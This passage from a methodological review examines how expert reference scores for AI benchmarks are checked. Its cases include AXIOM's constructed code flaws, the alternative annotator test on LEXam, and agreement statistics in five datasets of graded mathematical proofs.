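| Executed tests | the program works in the tested cases | a wrong score, or a faulty or weak test | untested behaviour |
| Scores fixed by construction | experts notice the planted flaws | a missed flaw, or a flaw with less effect than intended | kinds of flaw that nobody planted |

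### A fresh panel

The second panel should learn the task from the written rubric alone. If it has the same trainer as the first panel, or reads the first panel's notes, it may inherit the same misreadings.

Two panels' average scores won't correlate perfectly even if they measure the same quality, because both contain noise. The correlation to expect is:

expected correlation = √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)

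In SummEval, the experts' coherence scores barely predicted the crowdworkers'. Given the reliabilities Narayanan found for coherence, the two sets of scores would have correlated at about 0.81 if both groups had measured the same thing. A gap this large means that the panels were judging different qualities, but it doesn't show which panel was right.

Agreement between panels is weaker evidence that the scores are correct if the panelists had the same education. All 12 teachers in the study of teaching videos accepted the same mistake about DNA replication, and another 12 teachers might have accepted it too.

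### Another protocol

Experts can also judge the same answers in a different way. A well-known example comes from machine translation, where crowdworkers' ratings had helped rank systems in a yearly competition. Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, instead had professional translators mark each error in the output of top systems and classify its type and severity. A major error usually lowered the score by five points and a minor error by one point. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' ratings, and human translations scored clearly better than machine output.

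The result was a serious reason to question the older ratings, but it doesn't show that marking errors is better than rating. Besides using a different protocol, the professionals differed from the crowdworkers in skill and saw the whole document, so the protocol alone may not explain the result.

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) cites a smaller experiment by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, in which the same four instructors scored the same 20 physics answers with two kinds of rubric. The ICC was 0.88 with a holistic rubric, which asks for one overall judgment, and 0.94 with a checklist. For middling answers alone, it was 0.28 with the holistic rubric and 0.89 with the checklist. The instructors could evidently agree on these answers when the rubric specified what to look for. But instructors using a checklist can also agree on the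 wrong things, so this is evidence that the checklist improved reliability, not that it improved validity.

Pairwise comparison is a useful alternative to rating because experts don't have to agree on a scale. In the running example, experts A and B both gave the sixth answer a 6 and the fourth a 1, while C gave them a 0 and a 2. A new expert who sees the two answers side by side only has to say which is better. If they choose the sixth, C's 0 was probably a mistake.

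Pairs with a gap of one or two points are the most informative, since nearly everyone will correctly order a pair with a five-point gap. But pairwise comparison can't detect leniency, because adding a point to every score leaves the order unchanged.

### Official marks that students can appeal

Students have a strong reason to look for mistakes in their exam marks, which is a safeguard most benchmarks lack. Pathak and colleagues compared official marks with those of an AI grader based on GPT-5.5 for 520 handwritten submissions from a national physics olympiad exam in India, from the camp that selects the country's team, and from a university course in quantum mechanics.

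One examiner marked each question, a second checked the mark, and the two settled any concerns before the marks were released. Students could then request regrading in the national exam, while in the other two exams they could inspect their papers and discuss the marks with examiners. The AI grader had the same rubrics as the examiners but couldn't see their marks.

After a first round of grading, the researchers studied the disagreements and clarified the rubric for three questions. They also told the grader to work page by page and note where it found the evidence for each mark. It then graded everything again.

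| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of total scores with official totals | 0.91–0.97 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Question parts with identical marks | 63% | 70% |
| Question parts more than one point apart | 13% | 7% |
| Identical marks where the official mark was partial credit | 25% | 33% |
| Top 40 in the national exam also in the AI grader's top 40 | 31 | 31 |
| Top ten in the national exam also in the AI grader's top ten | 3 | 7 |
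| Members of the five-person team also in the AI grader's top five | 5 | 5 |

The totals agree far better than the individual marks, since errors on different parts of an exam partly cancel out. The official totals therefore have good independent support, but a benchmark that uses the mark for each part as a separate reference score has much less. Even in the second round, about 500 of the 7,058 marks differed by more than a point. Nobody independently regraded a sample of these, so it is unknown how often the examiners were wrong.

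The first round is the cleaner test because the researchers revised the instructions after seeing where the grader disagreed with these same official marks. For one thermodynamics question, they regraded only the 72 submissions with large disagreements, and the average gap fell from 38% to 17% of the available marks. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without a better rubric, because large gaps tend to shrink on regrading when a grader's marks are partly random.

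Some conflicts came from a gap in the rubric rather than a wrong mark. One question required a graph of a thermodynamic cycle, and the rubric allotted half a point for the correct shape without mentioning how the lines should curve. The examiners knew that the curvature mattered, but the AI grader gave the half point to graphs whose lines curved the wrong way. Once the rubric specified the curvature, the grader stopped doing this in the cases the researchers had identified.

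Appeals also mostly raise marks, since students seldom complain that a mark is too high. If examiners are too harsh as often as they are too generous, and appeals correct only the harsh mistakes, the final marks will be slightly too generous. In the first round, the AI grader gave higher total scores than the examiners on average in every exam. Uncorrected harsh marks are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the grader was probably too lenient.

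The grader's confidence levels and review requests were of limited use for deciding which marks to recheck. In the selection camp, the grader gave 1,724 of its 1,898 marks with high confidence and no request for review, but 87 of these differed from the official mark by more than a point. Rechecking only the other 174 would have found about 60 of the roughly 150 differences that large.

### Executed tests

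For computer programs, running tests is a good alternative to a second expert's opinion. Test results aren't affected by fatigue or tidy code, so their errors have little in common with those of a human reader. If an expert gives full marks to a program that fails a test, someone can inspect the failing case and find out whether the program or the test is at fault.

Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence of a program's quality than failing them is of its faults. A program may pass because the tests are too weak, as many were in SWE-Bench Pro, and tests of behaviour don't measure whether the code is readable or easy to maintain. For either reason, an expert may be right to give a low score to a program that passes every test. Tests can therefore check only part of an expert score, and the researchers need to know which part.

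### AXIOM: scores fixed by construction

A benchmark can also start with good answers and damage them in known ways, so that each answer has an intended score before anyone grades it. AXIOM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*) does this for programs. It scores a program by the effort needed to make it ready for use, and has 45 rules for making programs worse or rewriting them without making them worse. Each rule limits the score a program can get after the change.

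| Score | Repair needed | Rules with this ceiling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 5 | rewrite the code in another style |
| 4 | works, but needs a small change to improve quality | 10 | replace descriptive names with single letters |
| 3 | works, but needs restructuring to improve quality | 9 | duplicate code instead of calling a function |
| 2 | needs a small change to work | 11 | introduce an off-by-one error |
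| 1 | needs restructuring to work | 10 | remove the condition that ends a recursion |
| 0 | rewriting is easier | none | pair the program with an unrelated task |

The researchers wrote three rules for each ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed more, and the researchers checked that each one matched its ceiling. To make a program with a given target score, AXIOM then works as follows:

1. It starts from a correct program and randomly chooses how many rules to apply.
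2. It picks rules with ceilings between the target and 5, including at least one whose ceiling equals the target. The lowest ceiling in the sequence is the target score.
3. A language model checks that each rule suits the program and applies it.
4. Tests run on the final version. A program with a target of 3 or 4 must pass them all, and one with a target of 1 or 2 must fail at least one.
5. An algorithm selects programs that differ as much as possible from each other.
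6. An expert reviews each program and confirms or changes the target score.

In one example, the original program removes everything except digits from a phone number and then checks the result. AXIOM first adds a harmless variable, which limits the score to at most 5. It then makes the program convert the text to a number before removing the non-digit characters, so the program fails on normal phone numbers. A small change would fix this, so the score is 2.

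The final expert review is necessary because the ceilings are only upper limits. Two small bugs may together require restructuring, and a rule that usually harms readability may make little difference to a short program. For each program, the expert saw a comparison with the undamaged version, the list of rules, the test results and two automatic reports on code quality. The tests had already shown whether the program worked, so the expert only had to choose between 1 and 2 for a faulty program and between 3, 4 and 5 for a working one. The review took 14 hours, or about 25 seconds per program, and 1,431 of the 1,962 target scores (73%) stayed the same.

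The 73% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the final benchmark includes 330 programs that were given a score of 0 by design, since they belong to another task. If the expert left all of these scores unchanged, the expert kept 67% of the other targets. Choosing at random among the permitted scores would have kept about 40%, so 67% is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

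The list of rules may also have biased the expert. Each rule belongs to a single score level, so the list almost reveals the target score. In the study of teaching videos, experts often failed to reject planted wrong scores even after forming their own opinions, and AXIOM's expert had no chance to form one first. The expert changed 531 scores, so wasn't simply approving everything, but might have changed more without the list.

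Two further experts reviewed 196 of the programs and reached a kappa of 0.967. This is very high, but if they had the same list of rules, they may have agreed because the list pointed them to the same answers. Wang and colleagues report no blind scoring to test this. In such a test, experts could score 200 programs, half with the list and half without. If the share of scores that matched the target differed between the two halves by more than about 12 percentage points, chance would be unlikely to explain it. At 25 seconds per program, the scoring would take one expert less than an hour and a half.

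A second problem is that the expert could see the undamaged version, while an AI grader normally can't. The reference score may therefore reflect how much AXIOM changed the program instead of the smallest repair needed. This could help explain why no automatic method could tell small repairs from restructuring. None exceeded 0.10 on the Matthews correlation, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

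The way a benchmark is built can also favour some grading methods. Simple measures of similarity to the original solution recognised high-quality code better than AI graders did, with Matthews correlations of 0.25–0.33 against 0.05–0.15. But AXIOM made the damaged programs by altering that solution, so their distance from it partly reflects those alterations. The same measures would probably do worse on programs written from scratch by people or models.

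Despite these problems, construction reveals errors that a panel might never notice, because the researchers know that a flaw exists. Construction works best when the flaw is factual, such as a failing test, and less well when the score depends on how much the flaw matters.

### Experts who judge a second score after giving their own

Researchers can also show experts the alternative score and ask what they think of it. The July 2026 benchmark of business cases, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, did this only after the experts had scored the answer themselves, so that the alternative score would not influence their first judgment. Three people trained in grading business cases each read the question and the instructor's solution, wrote a rubric, and scored a model's answer. They then saw the automatic rubric and the AI grader's score, said whether these were acceptable,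 and compared them with their own.

The agreement figures come from ten assignments that all three people completed:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between human and automatic scores | 0.54 |
| Human and automatic scores within ten percentage points | 40% |
| Two humans' scores within ten percentage points | 47% |
| Automatic score acceptable or mainly acceptable | 96% |
| Automatic score preferred or judged equivalent to the expert's own | 74% |

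Only 40% of the automatic scores were close to the experts' blind scores, but the experts later accepted nearly all of them. Several scores may have been defensible, since the experts had written different rubrics, or the AI grader's written reasons may have persuaded them. To separate these explanations, researchers could show some experts the automatic score without its reasons. They could also ask a different expert to choose between the two scores without knowing which came from the AI.

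Because each person wrote a rubric, the gap between their scores mixes disagreement about what to reward with disagreement about whether the answer contained it. Having the experts rescore the answer with the automatic rubric would show how much of the gap came from the rubrics.

Ten assignments are too few for firm conclusions. The 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.22 to 0.75 if the three experts' scores for the same answer count as separate evidence, and −0.14 to 0.87 if each assignment counts once. The appropriate interval is somewhere between these two, since the three experts judged the same ten answers. The difference between 40% and 47% is two pairs of scores out of 30. This sample can support little more than the paper's own conclusion that automatic scores point in the same direction as expert judgment.

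### The alternative annotator test

If no outside standard exists, researchers can hold out one expert and use the others as the standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a formal test of whether an AI grader can replace a human scorer. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 answers:

1. Leave out one expert.
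2. For each answer, measure how far the grader's score is from the remaining experts' scores, and do the same for the excluded expert. With graded scores, the distance is the root mean square error. With categories, the test uses the share of remaining experts who chose the same label.
3. Count how often the grader is at least as close as the excluded expert, and how often the expert is at least as close as the grader. A tie counts for both.
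4. Subtract a margin from the expert's share to allow for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the expert's reduced share.
6. Repeat this for every expert and correct for having run several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

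For each excluded expert, the significance test uses:

t = (expert's share − grader's share − margin) / standard error

A clearly negative t means that the grader wins.

With a margin above zero, a grader that is worse than every expert can pass if the benchmark is large enough. Suppose that the excluded expert is closer on 45% of answers, the grader is closer on 35%, and they tie on the rest. Ties count for both, so the shares are 65% for the expert and 55% for the grader. With a margin of 0.2 and 100 answers, t is −1.1 and the grader doesn't win. With 400 answers and the same percentages, t is −2.2 and it does. This may be acceptable to someone who wants cheap scores, but testing whether the grader is as good as an expert requires a margin of zero.

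Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. The models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current graders. A more lasting limitation is that the best possible grader under their test doesn't have to be right. The researchers prove that this grader gives the average of the experts' scores, or the majority label when the scores are categories.

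The sixth answer in the running example, with its scores of 6, 6 and 0, shows the problem.

| Grader's score | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | grader closer | grader closer | grader closer |
| 6 | tie | tie | grader closer |
| 0 | tie | tie | tie |

If experts A and B give an answer a 6 and expert C gives it a 0, a grader that gives it a 4 beats all three experts in the test, although the right score is either 6 or 0. If C has found a fatal flaw, a grader that also finds it and gives a 0 only ties with each expert. The test measures how close a grader's scores are to the group's, so it can't detect a mistake that most of the experts make.

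The choice of experts also affects the result. Calderon and colleagues warn that a model might pass because the human annotators are weak, and ask researchers to report who the annotators are and how well they agree. If agreement is low, they recommend a margin below 0.1 and more answers. They also describe a version for projects with one trusted expert, which compares how closely the grader and several nonexperts match that expert. This version is easy to pass if the nonexperts are poor.

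### LEXam: a grader that beat three lawyers

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the test without any margin in *LEXAM*. Their benchmark, LEXam, contains questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three experts with Swiss law degrees received brief instructions and independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. To keep models from favouring their own answers, the AI grader gave each answer the lowest score from three models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3).

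| Excluded expert | Grader closer | Expert closer | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 | 0.002 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 | 0.009 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 | 0.001 |

For each of the three lawyers, the grader's scores on these 50 answers were usually closer to the other two lawyers' scores than that lawyer's own scores were. This is a stronger result than passing with a margin of 0.2.

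LEXam's grader was closer than the excluded expert on 34 to 37 of 50 answers, which is almost suspiciously good. If the experts' errors are independent and equally large, even a grader that made no errors would be closer on only about 70% of answers, or 35 out of 50. Chance could explain part of this result, since 50 answers is a small sample, but there are two other likely reasons.

First, the experts probably differed in severity or in how much of the scale they used. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a quadratic-weighted kappa of only 0.49. If one expert is strict and another lenient, a grader that scores in between will beat both, even if it is no better at recognising good legal reasoning. Adjusting the experts' scores for severity before the test would show how much of the grader's lead remains.

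Second, Fan and colleagues appear to have chosen the grader using the same 50 answers. They tested several models and combinations on them and kept a combination that passed. If ten unrelated graders each had a long-run win rate of 60%, they would average 30 wins on 50 answers, but the best of the ten would typically have about 35. The real candidates were related, so the effect would be smaller, but the correction for testing three experts doesn't account for it. Testing the chosen combination on 50 new answers would avoid this problem.

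The test also can't show that the grader's scores are legally correct. If the lawyers and the grader both rely on a professor's model answer that contains an error, they will agree on the wrong score. The evidence supports the claim that the grader reproduces the shared judgment of these three lawyers at least as well as one of them does. This is narrower than Fan and colleagues' claim that the grader is a statistically justified replacement for experts on open questions.

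*Judge's Verdict* uses a simpler comparison, requiring a grader's kappa to be within one standard deviation of the humans' average. If that average is 0.80, the grader needs at least 0.78 when the standard deviation is 0.02, but only 0.70 when it is 0.10. The alternative annotator test, by contrast, is harder to pass when the remaining experts are inconsistent, because noise in their scores makes a significant win less likely.

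### Splitting the data when training graders

Researchers can also train a grader on expert scores, but they must then hold some back to test it. They usually split the answers at random between training and test sets, which gives misleading results when several answers belong to the same question. If each question has ten answers and 80% of all answers are in the training set, almost every test answer shares its question with a training answer. The grader can then do well on the test by memorizing the correct result for each question, without learning how to judge a solution.

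All answers to one question should therefore be on the same side of the split, and sometimes the groups need to be larger. The business benchmark has 615 questions from 238 cases, and the difficulty of questions from the same case is correlated (an ICC of 0.22), so all questions from a case should stay together. In AXIOM's benchmark, a damaged program should stay with its original. The same applies to programs with a score of 0, which come from one task but appear under another. Grouping them only by the task they appear under would put some of the same code on both sides.

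The right split depends on how the grader will be used. If a school will use it on next year's answers to the same exam questions, testing it on new answers to those questions is appropriate. If developers will use it on new questions, the test must contain new questions. LEXam takes its 300 development questions from 60 courses and leaves other questions from those courses in the test set. This split measures how well a grader handles new questions in familiar courses, but not how it would do in a new area of law.

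An AI grader trained on one expert's scores may learn that expert's severity along with the rubric. If the same expert also scored the test set, the learned severity will look like accuracy. Having other experts score the test answers reveals the problem, provided the researchers can distinguish a difference in severity from poor judgment.

A benchmark needs three sets in all:

- The training set is for fitting the model or supplying worked examples.
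- The development set is for choosing the model, the wording of the prompt, the pass mark and any severity correction.
- The final test set is for measuring the chosen grader once.

If there are too few questions for three sets, researchers can set aside the final test questions and use cross-validation in the machine-learning sense on the rest, for example by dividing them into five groups and holding out each in turn.

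Researchers often forget that adjusting a prompt is a form of training. Someone who reads the grader's mistakes on the test answers and rewrites the instructions has fitted the grader to those answers, even if no model weights changed. Pathak and colleagues' second round has this weakness, and LEXam's choice of models appears to have it too. In both cases, the answers already used have become development data, and the grader should be tested on newly scored answers. Experts should score this final set most carefully, because errors in it directly distort the published result.

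## The steps together: five datasets of graded mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs are hard to grade, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. Taste should therefore cause less disagreement among experts than it does with essays or research plans, which makes scoring mistakes easier to study. Five projects from 2025 and 2026 had experts grade proofs, and each combined the steps differently.

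*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the five datasets, with 5,062 proofs by six AI models. Thirteen judges labelled each proof correct or incorrect over four weeks. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it.

ProofBench, the dataset from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, contains 435 proofs by three models. Three experts with competition experience scored them from 0 to 7.

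IMO-Bench comes from Google DeepMind's *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. For its proof-writing benchmark, experts scored 840 solutions by 14 models on a scale from 0 to 7. A companion set for testing graders, IMO-GradingBench, has another 1,000 scored solutions.

QEDBench covers university mathematics. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (*QEDBENCH*, 2026) recruited 48 specialists whose training ranged from doctoral coursework to a completed doctorate. The specialists graded over 1,300 proofs by five models on a six-level scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1).

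Ospanov and colleagues published the smallest dataset in October 2026. They inserted errors into 48 solutions to six olympiad problems, and two experts graded the solutions.

| | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench | IMO-Bench | QEDBench | Ospanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | correct or incorrect | 0–7 | 0–7 | six levels, 0–1 | 0–7 |
| Practice round | about 300 proofs | 108 proofs | not in main text | not in main text | not in main text |
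| Proofs with two scorers | about 10% | 41% | not in main text | "whenever possible" | all |
| Handling of disagreements | coordinator looked for the cause | discussion if more than one point apart | not in main text | third expert decided | discussion |
| Agreement between experts | 90.4% same label | 87.5% within one point | not in main text | not in main text | 85% within one point |
| Measured before discussion | not stated in main text | yes, by inference | – | – | yes |

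### Preparing the experts and the rubrics

In the Open Proof Corpus pilot, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and a second judge graded roughly a third of them. The team encouraged the judges to ask about even small ambiguities and used the answers to refine the instructions, for example on how many omissions a correct proof may contain. Only two experts took part in ProofBench's practice round. They then passed on what they had learned, so at least one of the three people who scored the benchmark learned the conventions second-hand.

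Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, generated ProofBench's marking schemes. Experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. While testing earlier versions, the experts complained that many schemes gave points just for stating a lemma, or followed the official solution so closely that other useful partial results earned nothing. The researchers therefore told the scorers to use the scheme as a reference, not a rigid checklist.

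The AI graders received the same grading schemes as the experts, which helped their scores agree with the experts' scores. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem instead, its average error rose from 0.96 points to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme. ProofBench's reference scores therefore depend partly on which of several possible schemes the experts used.

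QEDBench also started from AI-written rubrics, which experts revised to match their own standards. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned problems only to people who had published in the relevant field. Specialists are more likely to notice a subtle error, but using different experts for each field makes it hard to compare fields. The AI graders tended to be more lenient than the experts in combinatorics and harsher in complex analysis. For complex analysis, Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that AI graders penalize proofs for omitting routine steps, while experts accept the omissions. But the same pattern across the two fields would appear if the combinatorics experts were stricter than the complex analysis experts. Having some experts grade proofs in both fields would help separate the two explanations.

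### Which proofs get a second scorer

A second expert scored 41% of ProofBench, but this sample was not random. It consisted of every problem from 2025 and every problem from two competitions, the European Girls' and the Asian Pacific olympiads, for a total of 61 of the 145 problems.

The 36 problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition, make up a quarter of the benchmark, but none had a second scorer. The researchers converted the Putnam's usual 0–10 scale to 0–7, and its proofs had the highest average scores. The 87.5% agreement may therefore not apply to them. The researchers checked the scores more thoroughly in a separate set of 464 proofs, where a second expert scored half of the proofs for every problem.

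In the Open Proof Corpus, about 500 proofs each had two judges. If this total includes the pilot, four experienced judges graded about a fifth of these proofs under close supervision. Agreement between judges may have been lower in the later work.

QEDBench's experts spent over 1,000 hours on grading. With five solutions to each of 272 problems, that is about 44 minutes per proof, or 22 minutes per expert if every proof was graded twice. Gonzalez and colleagues gave a zero whenever a model failed to return a solution after repeated attempts. These scores needed no judgment, so any agreement figure should leave them out.

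### Errors that judges overlook

The coordinator of the Open Proof Corpus examined cases where two judges disagreed, to see whether the cause was a misunderstanding, an unclear instruction or an error that one judge had missed. Most of the disagreements came from missed errors, and Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that clearer instructions could not have resolved these cases.

Dekoninck and colleagues use the formula for independent errors to estimate from the 90.4% agreement that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. This estimate assumes that every proof is equally easy to misjudge, which is unlikely if most mistakes are overlooked flaws.

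Suppose instead that judges err only on proofs with a subtle flaw, and that each judge misses such a flaw half the time. Two judges then disagree on half of these proofs. Since they disagree on 9.6% of all proofs, 19.2% must have a subtle flaw. Each judge wrongly accepts half of those, so the error rate is 9.6%, almost twice the published estimate. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs in the corpus, so more than a fifth of the accepted proofs would be flawed.

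In this example, both judges miss the flaw in 4.8% of all proofs, and because they agree, the mistake goes unnoticed. There is no evidence that real flaws are this hard to find, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out. Planting known errors in some proofs would show how many the judges miss.

Another remedy is to point judges to possible errors. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a list of potential problems written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was told not to give a verdict. The judges said this made them faster and more accurate. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

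That is some reassurance that the judges weren't just following the model. But if the lists had helped them find many errors that o4-mini had also found, the match should have improved. Withholding the list from one judge in each pair, chosen at random, would be a better test of both bias and usefulness. ProofBench offered its experts an AI judgment of the proof, which is more likely to anchor them than a list of things to check.

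The experts in the October 2026 study found errors more easily because the grading website of Ospanov and colleagues showed the correct solution alongside the altered one. An expert could spot many of the errors by comparing the two texts, which isn't possible with a proof that a model wrote from scratch. The remaining disagreement was therefore probably more about how many points to deduct for an error than about whether the error was there.

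### From disagreement to a final score

In ProofBench, the two scores differed by more than one point on about 22 of the roughly 180 double-scored proofs, and the experts discussed these. They had to agree first on whether each proof was incorrect (0), made partial progress (1–3), was nearly complete (4–6) or was fully correct (7), and then on the exact score.

The one-point threshold doesn't fit these categories well. Scores of 6 and 7 don't trigger a discussion because they are only one point apart, even though one expert thinks the proof is complete and the other doesn't. Scores of 0 and 1 also fall in different categories without triggering a discussion. Although the paper describes all final scores as the result of consensus, 59% of the proofs had only one scorer.

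Experts who must settle on one score always agree in the end, so it matters whether their agreement was measured before or after they talked. ProofBench's 87.5% must have been measured before the discussions, because they would have removed any gap of more than one point. But the scores may not have been fully independent, because *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* mentions in its appendix that the experts worked together in meeting rooms.

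Ospanov and colleagues explain in their appendix that each expert graded all 48 solutions alone, and that the two then went through their disagreements and recorded a single grade for each solution. The main text of the Open Proof Corpus paper doesn't say when the 90.4% was measured, but the error calculation makes sense only if it was measured before any discussion.

IMO-Bench's paper says that olympiad scores are usually consistent across graders. This is a general remark about human competitions and doesn't measure how consistently the experts scored the 840 AI solutions. AI models may write more proofs that look convincing but contain a fatal error, and graders are most likely to disagree on these.

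### Good averages, wrong scores

IMO-Bench's correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 are computed from models' average scores over 30 problems, and a short calculation shows that they can be this high even when the errors on single proofs are large.

On the basic problems, the models' average scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Suppose the grader's random error on one proof has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Over 30 problems, this shrinks to 2.5 / √30 = 0.46 points, and the correlation of the averages is:

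1.7 / √(1.7² + 0.46²) = 0.97

A grader that is typically off by 2.5 points out of 7 would therefore match the published correlation. IMO-Bench's grader may have been more accurate than that, but the correlation can't show that it was.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* also includes a confusion matrix for the 840 solutions, which is more informative about individual proofs. It shows that the grader most often confused incorrect solutions with partial ones. In one case, experts gave 6 points to an unusual solution whose key lemma lacked a condition that was easy to supply, but the grader marked the whole solution wrong.

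The correlation of averages dropped to 0.87 across 170 systems that Google DeepMind built while developing its IMO entry. One possible reason is that versions of one company's system differ less in quality than 14 public models do, so the same grading errors matter more. Developers compare versions in this way when they check whether their latest one is an improvement.

In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues report a similar example with pass rates. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and the AI grader DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest match among the seven AI graders. But DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. It therefore disagreed with the experts on about 21% of all proofs, but the two kinds of disagreement mostly cancelled out in the pass rate.

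### Agreement figures that can't be ranked

Agreement was 90.4% for the Open Proof Corpus, 87.5% for ProofBench and 85% for the October 2026 study. These rates can't be used to rank the datasets, because agreeing on one of two labels is a different task from coming within one point on an eight-level scale. If two people each labelled a random 43% of proofs correct, they would agree 51% of the time. How often two random scores would fall within one point depends on how the scores are spread out.

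The ranking can also change with the measure. Ospanov and colleagues had experts check a sample of 50 solutions with errors that an AI model had inserted, and reported the same statistics as for the 48 made by hand:

- Identical scores: 58% for the handmade solutions, 51% for the AI-made ones.
- Scores within one point: 85% for the handmade solutions, 100% for the AI-made ones.
- Quadratic-weighted kappa: 0.76 for the handmade solutions, 0.78 for the AI-made ones.

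By one measure, the experts agreed more on the handmade set than on the AI-made set. By another, they agreed much more on the AI-made set, and by the third, they agreed about equally on both.

The choice of proofs matters even more. ProofBench's best grader, which takes the median of five o3 runs, came within a point of the experts on 77.7% of the benchmark's proofs and on 93.1% of proofs by two weaker models. About 70% of the weaker models' proofs deserved a zero, which made them easy to grade. This is why the ProofBench researchers had used strong models for the main benchmark.

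Comparing weighted kappas across datasets can be misleading. Ospanov and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with freely available weights, the reference solutions and marking schemes, and it reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench but only 0.36 on solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The 0.80 is not evidence that the model grades better than an expert, even though it is higher than the 0.76 between the two human experts in the October 2026 study, because the two values come from different proofs.

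### How well newer graders do

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. The best grader on the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 with a majority vote over five runs, matched the judges' labels 90.8% of the time, about as often as the judges matched each other. On IMO-GradingBench, o3 placed 54% of solutions in the correct category out of four, without a reference solution or marking scheme. Random guessing would have been right about 25% of the time.

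Newer graders still made many mistakes. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts', and it passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Gonzalez and colleagues also gave it a stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. The experts had graded with the more permissive rubric, so a grader that followed the stricter one faithfully should have agreed with them less. GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement hardly changed, which is weak evidence that it ignored the stricter rubric.

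In the October 2026 study, no model with an ordinary grading prompt reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the experts' agreed grades, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without that material, the best model reached 0.53. With both, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached up to 0.66, compared with 0.76 between the experts. This gap could be chance, because with only 48 solutions, a value of 0.66 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.46 to 0.80. The solutions also came from just six problems. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

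Gemini 3 Pro gave scores about 1.4 points too high on average, and a majority vote over 16 runs was no better than a single run because the runs mostly made the same mistakes. When grading one solution that deserved a zero, the model correctly rejected the opening definition but still gave full credit for later steps that depended on it.

Ospanov and colleagues had more success with a method that makes the model argue for every score from 0 to 7 and then rate how well each argument fits the proof. The method collects more ratings for the scores that look most plausible. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's average excess to 0.3 points and raised its weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. Part of the improvement may come from a rule that picks the lowest score when arguments tie, which helps with a lenient grader but would make a strict one worse.

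## What a benchmark should report about its scores

To judge a benchmark's scores, readers depend on the paper's account of how experts produced them. Most papers leave out much of what readers need.

### What papers report in practice

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets at leading conferences on language research. The first author coded all of them. In 298 of the papers, people had labelled or written the data.

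| Information in the paper | Share of the 298 papers |
|---|---|
| Labelling scheme, interface or guidelines | 60% |
| Agreement between annotators | 52% |
| Pilot study | 22% |
| Annotator training | 18% |
| Estimated error rate | 18% |

Only one paper mentioned training for experts. In 46% of the papers where researchers had to combine several labels into one, the method is unclear.

The 52% makes the omission of agreement figures look somewhat worse than it is, because in 81 of the 298 papers people only wrote text, and agreement rarely applies to that. But even if all 156 papers with an agreement figure are among the other 217, more than a quarter of the 217 gave none. Klie and colleagues also consider their percentages optimistic, because their sample favours popular datasets from top conferences.

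In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and what expertise the annotators had for 86.5%. They reported training for only 18.7% and released guidelines for 34.1%. They gave less information about tasks in which people evaluated model output than about tasks in which people built a dataset.

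The AI model's extractions agreed with settled human codes about as well as two people agreed with each other (alpha of 0.61 and 0.59, respectively), so the overall percentages are more trustworthy than the entry for any one paper. Researchers may also have taken steps that their papers don't mention. Many probably train their annotators without reporting it, for example, and readers can't tell them apart from those who skipped the training.

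Studies that validate an AI model against human labels have similar gaps. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, screened 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks, eight of which had no reported validation. Sixteen of the papers compared the model with human labels or survey answers, but five of these gave no agreement figure for the human data.

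Some of the human samples were also tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. If a category applies to 2% of posts, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no example of it.

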